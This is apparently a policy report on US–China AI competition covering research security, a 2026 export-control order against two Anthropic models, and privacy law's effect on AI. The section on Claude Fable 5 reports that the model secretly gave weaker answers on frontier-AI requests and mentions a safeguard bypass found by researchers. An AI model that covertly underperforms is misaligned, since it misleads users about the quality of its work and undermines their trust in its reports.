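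The Pentagon also publishes the Section 1286 List of foreign institutions that it associates with problematic activity. The list affects who can get a grant and what applicants must disclose, and it can damage a university's reputation. A university that breaks the conditions of an award may face a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who obtain federal money dishonestly. These risks give cautious administrators a reason to refuse lawful collaborations, and the Pentagon added to the pressure when it ordered 30 universities to review their foreign partnerships.

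Congress has considered going further. A bill introduced in September 2025 would deny federal money for fundamental research, the category that the exclusion protects, if it is done with any Chinese university that supports its country's defence capabilities. Another proposal would have required universities to track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any later work with certain foreign organisations, but legislators did not include it in the annual defence law.

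Open publication can make a researcher easier to investigate. In February 2026 two congressional committee chairmen wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor's work with Chinese scientists, which they thought might have broken a law on NASA funding. They noted that the professor had co-authored about 58 papers acknowledging Energy Department support, 31 of them with a Chinese research centre on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations under export restrictions. Investigators could count the papers because they were public. A scientist deliberately passing secrets to China would be unlikely to reveal the connection in a journal.

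Visa limits may affect more people than any list. The main new limit was a four-year cap on student stays, which a judge struck down in November 2026. Foreign doctoral students in every field, including AI, are protected from the cap unless the government wins its appeal.

Scientific societies sometimes restrict researchers more than the law requires. In May 2019, the United States put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List. IEEE, an engineering society that runs many computing journals and conferences, then barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers. Chinese researchers protested. IEEE lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

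### What the China Initiative did to scientists

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, provides the best evidence of how such pressure affects researchers. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin in tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and about 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more.

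The survey probably overstates the fear somewhat. An advocacy group, the Asian American Scholar Forum, distributed it, and scientists who felt threatened had more reason to answer. Nobody had asked them the same questions before 2018. Xie and colleagues also tracked the addresses printed on scientists' papers, which do not depend on who chooses to answer a survey. More than 1,400 scientists of Chinese origin moved from American to Chinese institutions in 2021, about 22 per cent more than in 2020. The pandemic and better-funded Chinese universities may explain part of the increase.

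Fear can also reduce the output of people who stay. The two studies that Sampat described at the National Academies workshop found harm to researchers on both sides. Scientists who avoid federal grants will usually have less money for equipment and students. The Justice Department stopped the programme after just over three years, but scientists who had already left would not necessarily return.

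Joint publication has fallen as well, by some 20 per cent across all fields in recent years. Joint work in AI held up better at first. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023* found that the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors had roughly quadrupled since 2010, although it grew by only 2.1 per cent between 2020 and 2021, the slowest growth in the series. These figures do not show how much of the change was due to security policy, because closed borders also kept researchers apart in those years and Chinese scientists could find more good partners at home.

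### Could universities separate risky research from the rest?

Supporters of tighter research security argue that open laboratories are easy to exploit. Without breaking into anything, a visiting researcher can spend years beside the people who know a technique and learn what they never write down. American congressional investigators have described joint institutes, talent programmes and university partnerships through which China's armed forces can benefit from research funded by American taxpayers. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" also encourages civilian institutions to share technology with the armed forces, so even a colleague with no military job may pass on useful work.

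This is a serious argument, but it covers a wide range of research. In 1982, the Corson panel recommended restricting unclassified university research only if it met four conditions. AI clearly meets one of them, because discoveries are quickly put to use. It doesn't meet another, because the United States is no longer the only source of advanced AI methods. The other main source is China, the country the United States would be trying to exclude.

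The Quincy Institute's *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness In US Research Collaboration* proposes sorting research into three tiers. Scientists would rate each field on the kind of harm that collaboration might cause, how likely it is and how bad it would be. A field with low ratings on all three would be green and fully open. One elevated rating would make it yellow, and researchers would have to register projects and limit their partners, perhaps to close allies. Two high ratings, or the possibility of catastrophe alone, would make it red and restrict it to American researchers. Universities and scientific societies would run the system, with government officials as advisers, so that scientists would not have to guess which projects might later get them into trouble.

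The institute's best argument is still that China now leads in much of science. It cites the Nature Index, which counts papers in 145 leading journals. In the natural sciences, China scored 32,122 for its output in 2024, compared with 22,083 for the United States. Chinese researchers also produced 56 per cent of the output in applied sciences. These figures need some caution, because about 57 per cent of citations to Chinese papers come from within China, compared with 37 per cent for American papers. The United States still leads in biology and health, but Chinese institutions hold the top ten places in chemistry.

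The proposal is more restrictive than its name suggests. It urges Americans to work with whichever country leads a field, but in places it limits the yellow tier to allies, which would exclude China. It also puts AI in the red tier for now. The institute expects experts to divide the field later, perhaps making theoretical machine learning green or yellow and keeping military AI red. If universities adopted the current draft, an American studying language models would need special clearance to work with a colleague in Toronto. That would be stricter than today's rules under the fundamental research exclusion.

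## What happened when the United States put export controls on a released AI model?

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar every foreigner from its two newest models. Anthropic then withdrew them from everyone, and the government lifted the order after 18 days. The order took away a tool but did not stop anyone from publishing a paper. Losing a tool can also hold back open research, now that scientists rely on models that a company or a government can switch off.

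### The limits Anthropic set first

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers checked users' requests. If a request seemed to concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but the older model handled most questions about biology and chemistry because the company had chosen to release Fable 5 quickly rather than make the filter more precise.

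Fable would also give a deliberately weaker answer, without telling the user, when someone asked for help with building frontier models, such as designing a training system or an AI chip. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted this limit from the original version of Fable's safety document. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company was worried about speeding up AI development in general, and particularly about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. This is a safety reason, though it also suits a company that wants to stay ahead of OpenAI and Google. Rivalry with China featured more clearly in the limit on distillation, which Anthropic justified partly by citing earlier attempts to copy Claude for competing models in "authoritarian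 countries".

Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limit "appalling". Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for its frontier research. The frontier would therefore keep advancing, and one company would hold more of the power. Anthropic's reasoning holds up against this objection only if its safeguards are better than its competitors'.

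Hidden limits can also spoil an experiment. Suppose a scientist asks Fable to write the code for testing a new training method, and the method performs badly. She can't tell whether the idea was poor or hidden limits had weakened the code. An open refusal would have delayed her, but it would not have led her to a false conclusion.

Anthropic apologised the next day and, in response to the protest, made the limit visible but kept it in place. Flagged requests then went to Opus 4.8 with a notice. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it had hidden the limit because users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a visible one takes longer to build. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the limit.

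The release also reduced customers' privacy. Because it feared misuse, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on the two models, including that of business customers, for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks. It promised not to train models on this data and to log each time an employee viewed it. The company admitted that the change hurt its relationship with customers.

### The order of 12 June

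At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would disable both models for all customers. Its other models remained available.

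The government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). The shutdown seems to have taken longer. Willison ran a script that sent Fable a greeting every minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. They had never used one to shut out every foreigner. In May 2025 the department had said it would withdraw a Biden-era rule on AI exports because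 the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

### Is using a model an export?

The order applied to people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. A Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa therefore faced the same restrictions as a customer in Toronto. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, noted that such controls could lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

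Many export lawyers doubted that the law applied. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user receives neither. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights and code stay on the company's servers. The government could reply that a rival can distil a model with access alone. But the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can work backwards from it to something like the original source code. If being able to reconstruct source code does not make object code a controlled release, being able to distil a model probably does not make an answer one either.

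The department's position also conflicted with its own past advice. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

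Officials also relied on a provision about technology that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Fable's reported hacking abilities gave them some factual basis for that concern. But it finds no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreign person or organisation, including a hospital in Norway, regardless of country or purpose.

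Some lawyers at least partly agreed with the government. Rozenshtein called its authority "plausible", arguing that a model's weights are clearly technology and that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might count as information needed to develop a controlled item. His reasoning supports controls on weights and dangerous answers more than a ban on every use of the model. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* found the government's case persuasive, on the grounds that officials who fear a leak should stop it first and debate the technical details later. That is a good reason to act quickly if the law already allows the action.

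Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to cancel the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which gave the court very little time to settle such a new question.

### Fear of misuse, rivalry or a grudge?

Both sides agree that the government issued the order because it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards that got the model to identify weaknesses in software. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that it refused. He described the flaw as serious and said the government used export controls reluctantly, as a last resort.

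Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same weaknesses. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness, and every model the company tried could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But if Anthropic is right about Kimi, keeping Fable from Chinese users did not deprive them of these abilities.

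The government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique, which suggests that its main concern was misuse. If it had wanted to keep foreigners from using a powerful American model, a better filter would not have been a reason to restore their access to Fable. The order also covered close allies, not just China. The legal scholar Peter Swire told Scientific American that the real goal was "to block use by everyone, Americans included". Washington had no law designed for recalling an AI model, so officials may have chosen export controls because they were available and quick.

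Rivalry was probably a secondary motive. The provision on military intelligence shows that officials at least considered China and Russia when they justified the order, and a Chinese agency that used Fable to break into American networks would be both a rival and a misuser. But the race argument is that a country should drop restraints to move faster, and here the government restrained one of its own leading companies.

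Hostility to Anthropic may also have contributed. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order while his department was fighting the company in court. A week after the shutdown, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* still left open whether national security, disdain for Anthropic or both had motivated the order.

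### What scientists lost

Most scientists lost little from the order because the interruption was short and they could still use Opus 4.8. Biologists lost more from Anthropic's own limits, which had no fixed end. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, mocked the limits by imagining Fable turning away a cancer researcher and becoming "a bit dumb" for an Alzheimer's researcher. A genomics researcher whose complaint appears with Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* would not try to use Fable.

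Anthropic's own scientists could use the unrestricted version. The company said Mythos 5 had sped up parts of their drug design about tenfold. It also said that Mythos 5, working mostly independently on genomics for about a week, had built a model that outperformed one recently published in the journal Science. If university laboratories cannot use the same tool, they will find it hard to compete with the company or check its results.

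The limits had a serious purpose. In one of Anthropic's tests, six teams each paired a biologist with an expert in using AI and had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists beat all three teams with specialists in plant disease. Six teams is a very small sample, but the result suggests that Mythos 5 can make up for scarce expertise, which would be as useful to someone designing a disease as to someone fighting one. Anthropic planned to give a small number of biologists fuller access, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* described better classifiers and trusted access as ways to extend it to more, though the company would still choose which scientists to trust.

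Dozens of cybersecurity leaders also warned that the government might be weakening American defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, feared a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". Repairing software and attacking it both start with finding its weaknesses, so a model that refuses to look for them can't help defenders either.

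The fundamental research exclusion gives academics little protection, because it does not entitle a university's foreign students to use a company's product. A laboratory with foreign members would have had to check every piece of software that might send requests to Fable, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to do the same. An open-weight model is safer in one respect, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a laboratory has already downloaded. Lambert said the episode had strengthened his wish to keep open AI science viable. He also argued that Anthropic should have arranged unrestricted access for academics and non-profit researchers from the start.

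### Did the order help Chinese companies?

Critics argued that the government was holding back American companies while their Chinese competitors carried on. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) cited two security evaluations that found Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If so, the restriction was setting the United States back without making it much safer. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, said that American laboratories had advanced quickly because each kept trying to overtake the others, and that government delays to releases weaken that pressure.

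Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic "Fable" Saga Proves* (2026) assumed that other leading models were at most a few months behind Fable and open ones less than a year behind. It concluded that a ban could only delay the danger. A delay may still be worthwhile if people use it to repair vulnerable software, but they would want the best available model for this, and the order took that model away from most of them.

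Customers also had a new reason to distrust American suppliers. Fortune (2026) reported in early July that many more American businesses were talking about open models, the most capable of which were Chinese. A company can run such a model on its own servers without sending data to China, although it risks damage to its reputation and an American ban. But talk is weak evidence of lost sales, and the low price of Chinese models was attracting customers anyway. The order probably helped Chinese companies a little, mainly by showing customers that an American model could suddenly become unavailable.

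### How the controls ended

In a second letter on 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day.

Anthropic had made concessions by then. Its new classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised to give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to let officials test the safeguards before a wide release. It also promised to report serious ways around those safeguards quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide security standard.

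The controls lasted eighteen days, which is very short for a national security restriction. The dispute over encryption exports lasted years, and the wartime patent orders stayed in force until the war ended. Anthropic objected publicly from the first evening, security experts signed a letter of protest, and a customer went to court. The government also had reason to compromise, because a long ban on a leading model could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. It is not known which of these mattered most. Neither a judge nor Congress ended the controls, and the officials who had imposed them by letter remained free to do so again.

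Officials soon showed that they might be able to limit a model's release without an order. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI announced that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to, and it gave officials the partners' names. It was following a 2 June executive order that set up voluntary cooperation on new models. A request is in principle easier to refuse than an order, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models in an evening. OpenAI complied but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

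In July a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed to put the power into law with a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Even in its statement of 12 June, Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that it did so under a statute and through a fair and transparent process.

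## Do weaker privacy rules give a country better AI?

Looser rules on personal data have probably helped Chinese companies sell face recognition, which learns from pictures of people. Police forces hold some of the largest collections of these pictures. There is little evidence that looser rules produce better language models, now the main area of competition between the United States and China. Language models learn mostly from public text, and their quality also depends heavily on computing power and research.

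### China as "the new Saudi Arabia"

The best-known version of the data argument comes from Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwan-born AI scientist who became one of China's leading venture capitalists. In September 2018 he told a forum that if data was the petroleum of the AI era, China would be Saudi Arabia (Gao and Wu, 2018, *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*). His book *AI Superpowers* also called China "the new Saudi Arabia", and American senators read advance copies, according to The Wire China.

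Lee thought AI was moving from an age of discovery, which favours brilliant researchers, to an age of implementation, in which competent engineers apply known methods. He expected access to data to matter most in this new age, and China had more than 800 million internet users (Fortune, 2018). His main examples were commercial. In mobile payments, he said, Tencent and Alibaba together had over a hundred times as much data as PayPal (China-Britain Business Council). Allison's warning about China a year later relied on the same assumption about data.

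People still make this argument. *The Weakest Link*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that permissive laws and extensive surveillance give China a structural advantage in collecting data.

One kind of data can rarely replace another, so the comparison with oil is misleading. Jason Matheny, then the director of CSET, called China's data advantage a myth and said that data is not "a general-purpose resource". A billion mobile payments would help a company target advertisements or decide who should get a loan, but training a model to find tumours on scans takes medical images, which hospitals hold and rarely publish. Training one to recognise faces takes many pictures of the same faces from different angles. Privacy law directly limits what a developer can do with any of this material. It is less restrictive for the books, articles, code and web pages used to train language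 models, although many web pages contain personal details too.

### What police footage did for face recognition

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) provides the best evidence for the data argument. Chinese police forces hire private companies to analyse surveillance video, which gives the companies access to footage that nobody can buy. A 2018 contract with a police department in Heilongjiang province, for example, required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A company can use such images, or an algorithm trained on them, to build commercial products such as software that tracks shoppers in a store.

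Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms and searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. To separate the effect of access to footage from the money, reputation and political connections that a police contract also brings, they compared two groups of firms that had won police work. Firms in the first group (387) got their first contract from a public security agency in a place with many surveillance cameras per person, while firms in the second (532) got their first such contract in a place with few. The first group probably had access to more footage. The researchers then counted the new software that each firm registered with the government.

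Over three years, firms with access to more footage released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20 per cent on their earlier output. They also released 2.9 more products for government use, so police work did not simply take engineers away from commercial projects. Firms in places with more cameras were older and had already produced more software, but the gap between the two groups had not been widening before the contracts, and adjusting for their earlier differences barely changed the result.

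The extra footage was probably not the main benefit of a police contract. By the same estimates, firms in places with many cameras released about 7.7 more commercial products over the three years, compared with 5.8 for firms in places with few. The extra footage therefore accounts for the difference of 1.9 products, or roughly a quarter of the larger gain. The rest could have come from money, experience, connections or the footage that firms in places with few cameras also received. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.9 products.

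Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) presented the research as a warning that strong data protection might "starve fledgling AI companies of the data they need to innovate". That warning goes beyond the evidence. Beraja and colleagues counted products but did not test how well they worked. They compared Chinese firms with one another, so their study does not show how much the footage helped China catch up with other countries. The study also measures access to government data, which a country can grant or refuse regardless of its rules on what companies collect themselves.

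The result may not extend to other kinds of data either, because a permissive law does not by itself put data such as hospital records into a usable form. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes institutional and technical obstacles that kept Chinese agencies outside policing from sharing data efficiently with companies.

A second study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examined why the police were buying by matching government contracts with reports of local unrest (9,267 episodes between 2014 and 2020, according to ScienceBlog). Local police bought more face recognition and more high-resolution cameras after unrest. To test whether the purchases worked, the researchers looked at weather that usually makes protests more likely. Such weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more of the technology.

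The companies also gained. In the two years after its first contract from a place with recent unrest, a firm released about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent, and became three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers inferred the political motive from the timing, and they do not claim that China's stability or its success in AI depends mainly on this cycle. But their findings suggest that the Chinese example would be harder for a democracy to copy. Repealing a consumer privacy law would not produce the same commercial benefit unless the police also bought surveillance systems on this scale and let companies use the footage.

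### What Europe's privacy law cost companies

The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, lets researchers test the effect of stricter rules. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47 per cent. Because nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, some of those never released would have become popular. The researchers estimated that consumers' benefit from apps would fall by 32 per cent in the long run.

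Google was also removing apps during the period these figures cover. In a reply, the University of Oxford (2022) noted Google's December 2017 announcement that it would remove outdated apps, the first removal on that scale in the store's ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from the store in a single day, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store showed no comparable drop in 2018.

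Janßen and colleagues thought that changes in Google's policies came too early or too late to explain the losses, but according to the Oxford reply they overlooked the clear-out. Their survey of 650 German developers is better evidence that the law itself did some damage. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. These answers suggest that the loss was real but probably much smaller than a third of all apps.

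Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, made a better comparison. They used records from a global cloud-computing company to track European firms and similar American firms from 2015 to 2021. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms were storing 26 per cent less data and using 15 per cent less computing than if they had followed the American trend. The researchers calculated that the law had raised the cost of data by 22 per cent on average, and by more for smaller firms. Draghi's complaint that Europeans pay about a fifth more for data matches this estimate closely.

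But data is a small part of most firms' costs. Storing it accounts for 23 per cent of what these firms spend on data and computing, so the combined bill rose by only 3.9 per cent. Total production costs rose by 0.6 per cent in software and by less than 0.1 per cent in manufacturing. Across all the firms in the industries studied, that still comes to €18.1 billion a year. An AI developer spends a much larger share of its money on data and computing than an ordinary software company does, so 3.9 per cent is probably the better guide to its rise in costs.

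The GDPR burdened small firms more than large ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as the most reliable finding in research on the law, more reliable than any single estimate of its cost. It also cites a 2.1 per cent fall in technology firms' profits, which it calls real but modest. If small firms suffer most, a government could help them by reducing their paperwork while keeping strict limits on the largest users of personal data.

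None of this research measured the quality of European AI. Demirer and colleagues excluded multinational companies and did not estimate the effect on innovation, which could be larger than the effect on costs. Their records end in 2021, before chatbots became widely used. They also did not put a value on the privacy people gained. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after the law, though part of the change continued an earlier trend.

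### Where language models get their data

AI companies reveal little about their training data, but a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires them to publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs early, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) expected other developers to copy their approach. According to PYMNTS, both list public information, private data from business partners, data from users who have not opted out, material people produced for training, and computer-generated (synthetic) data. Neither names any datasets, so outsiders can't tell how much each source contributes.

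Public text still contains personal data. Anthropic says it does not set out to train on such data, but that text from the internet incidentally includes it. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) from the training text of Pythia, a family of open models. Given the words that came before each one, the largest model reproduced 13.6 per cent of them exactly, and the smallest reproduced 2.7 per cent. They recommend filtering out such details before training. Losing the ability to reproduce strangers' phone numbers seems unlikely to make a country's models less competitive.

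Conversations with users are a more valuable kind of personal data, since they show what people ask for and where a model's answers fail. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that the developers it reviewed train on these conversations unless they explicitly rule it out, and that only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details first. A strict consent rule might therefore slow improvement somewhat. But a company gets more conversations by attracting more users, and the leading American companies already have customers around the world.

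Access to personal data has not put China ahead in language models. In December 2026 its best released model was about three months behind, and observers mostly blame a shortage of chips. *Two Loops* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026) describes the leading American laboratories as betting on superior hardware, while *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chinese developers are working around their limited computing power. Personal data may still help, since China might be further behind without it, but any advantage has been too small to make up for the shortage of chips.

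Chinese laboratories are accused of distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. *Nigel Cory Testimony* (Cory, 2026), evidence prepared for the same commission, treats distillation as a new part of China's strategy for acquiring data. Chinese citizens' medical or payment records cannot replace those answers. A large population does not guarantee plenty of good text, either. *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025), a commentary on the American political site Hot Air, argues that developers have less Chinese-language material to train on.

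Synthetic data weakens the argument further. Developers can train a model on mathematics problems or programming tasks that a computer generates and marks, which requires no personal records.

### How much performance privacy costs

Researchers have begun to measure the cost of protecting the people in a language model's training data. The strictest common method is differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the finished model. During training, the developer caps each example's influence and adds random noise. Suppose that D and D′ are two sets of training data that differ by one example, M is the training process, and S is any set of possible results. The method guarantees that

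P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 2, including a particular example can make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from that allowance.

Google used ε = 2 to train a small open-weight model with one billion parameters, described in *VaultGemma* (2025). It found no sign that the model had memorised its training text, whereas every earlier Gemma model it tested had memorised some. But the model was much less capable than Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. On a trivia test it scored 11, compared with 40 for Gemma 3 and 6 for OpenAI's old GPT-2. Google concluded that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

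This comparison exaggerates how much privacy law slows AI development, though a real five-year delay would be disastrous in a race. Gemma 3 also benefited from a newer training recipe, so the noise explains only part of the gap. More importantly, the GDPR does not require companies to train models with differential privacy. The protection that differential privacy offers is also limited. Google's guarantee applies separately to each passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so someone who appears in many passages gets less protection.

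A developer can also start with an existing model and apply differential privacy only when training it further on sensitive material. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested this with two small models and a looser guarantee, ε = 8. The accuracy of Meta's Llama fell from 90 to 77 per cent at sorting news articles, and from 80 to 48 per cent on a harder test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would score about 33 per cent. VaultGemma, which had been trained with differential privacy from the start, lost less on the news test, falling from 91 to 84 per cent. Better methods can therefore recover some of the loss, but this kind of privacy still substantially reduces the accuracy of small models.

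Simply removing names is less demanding, though its effects vary. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) examined the effect of masking personal details in text given to a finished model. Performance usually fell, and it collapsed on a test that required finding facts in documents. It improved on a test of truthfulness, perhaps because the models had fewer names to attach false claims to. Performance fell most for the most capable models. The study covered only finished models, so it does not show what masking the same details in training data would do.

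In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) give a rough guide to the effect of leaving data out of training altogether. They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on a large collection of web pages and the other on the same collection without sites that had blocked AI companies' crawlers, which made up 8 per cent of the text. The average score on tests of general knowledge was 42.5 with the blocked sites and 42.8 without them. Removing more than a thousand news publishers as well made almost no difference, partly because other sites repeat the same facts.

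Models did worse on medicine, however, when they lacked the major publishers' material. The experiment tested the effect of respecting publishers' wishes, not of withholding personal data, and larger models might be affected differently. Still, it shows that a law can make some text unavailable without making a general model worse, because much of the web is redundant. Specialised material is harder to replace, so the case for wider access to data is most convincing in health. A legislature could allow supervised research on patient records without loosening the rules for advertisers or the police.

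### How free are Chinese companies?

The race argument depends on Chinese developers being free to use personal data as they like. Lee did not expect that freedom to last, and according to the China-Britain Business Council he thought China would adopt a weaker version of the GDPR. China passed such a law, the Personal Information Protection Law, in 2021. Computer Weekly describes China's data rules as different from the GDPR but "neither absent nor unsophisticated".

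China's privacy law requires a company to have a person's consent or another listed ground to use personal data. Unlike the European law, it does not list legitimate interest as a general ground, so in this respect it is stricter on paper. Facial data counts as sensitive and normally requires separate consent. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of a company's annual turnover. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require a legal ground for any personal data used in training.

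The law also restricts the practice that Beraja and colleagues studied. It allows cameras in public places to collect images only for public security, unless the people filmed separately consent to another use. All the contracts in the study predate the law. If police forces and companies obey it, less footage should now go into commercial products, but outsiders have no good way to check.

Rules on face recognition followed in June 2025. Companies may not make it the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work, and they may not install it in places such as hotel rooms and changing rooms. A company that stores face data on 100,000 people must register with the authorities. But the rules exempt research and the training of algorithms within China, so they restrict a shop that scans its customers more than the developer of the software, who must still follow the 2021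 law.

The Chinese government enforces data law against companies, though not always for the sake of privacy. In 2022 it fined Didi, a ride-hailing company, about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), partly for collecting too much data about passengers, including their faces. Didi had earlier listed its shares in New York despite officials' reported misgivings, so the government may also have used the fine to enforce obedience.

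State agencies have much more freedom than companies. The 2021 law requires them to stay within their legal powers, but they need not inform people when doing so would hinder their work. If an agency breaks the law, a higher agency orders it to stop and may discipline the officials responsible. China has no independent court or regulator that could force the police to delete a database or to stop combining records the way officials did in Xinjiang.

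American and European companies therefore face Chinese rivals that must also comply with a privacy law, at least when they deal with consumers. The larger difference is in what data the police may collect and share with their suppliers. A country that wanted to match China on this would have to loosen the limits on its own government. The commercial benefit researchers have measured is in face recognition.

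## Is the European Union loosening data protection to compete in AI?

The European Union is trying to loosen its data protection rules, and competitiveness is the main reason its institutions give. By early December 2026 it had not changed the GDPR. National governments had agreed that companies should be able to train AI on personal data without consent, but the European Parliament had not taken a position. The proposals mostly concern companies, so they would not give European developers the kind of police footage that helped Chinese face-recognition firms.

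### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published a package of two bills called the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. One bill would amend the GDPR and several other data laws, and the other amended the AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to how risky its uses are (Ireland's Department of Enterprise, 2026).

The Commission's case was mostly about cost. It promised savings of €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The preamble to the data bill, reprinted in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), includes a promise to "radically lighten the regulatory load" and describes the availability of data as "a prerequisite for supporting competitive digital businesses". Its opening paragraphs do not name a rival country, but some supporters of the bill refer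 to international competition more directly. In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the law firm Noerr warned that without a clear rule on AI training, Europe risked a further disadvantage "in the global AI race".

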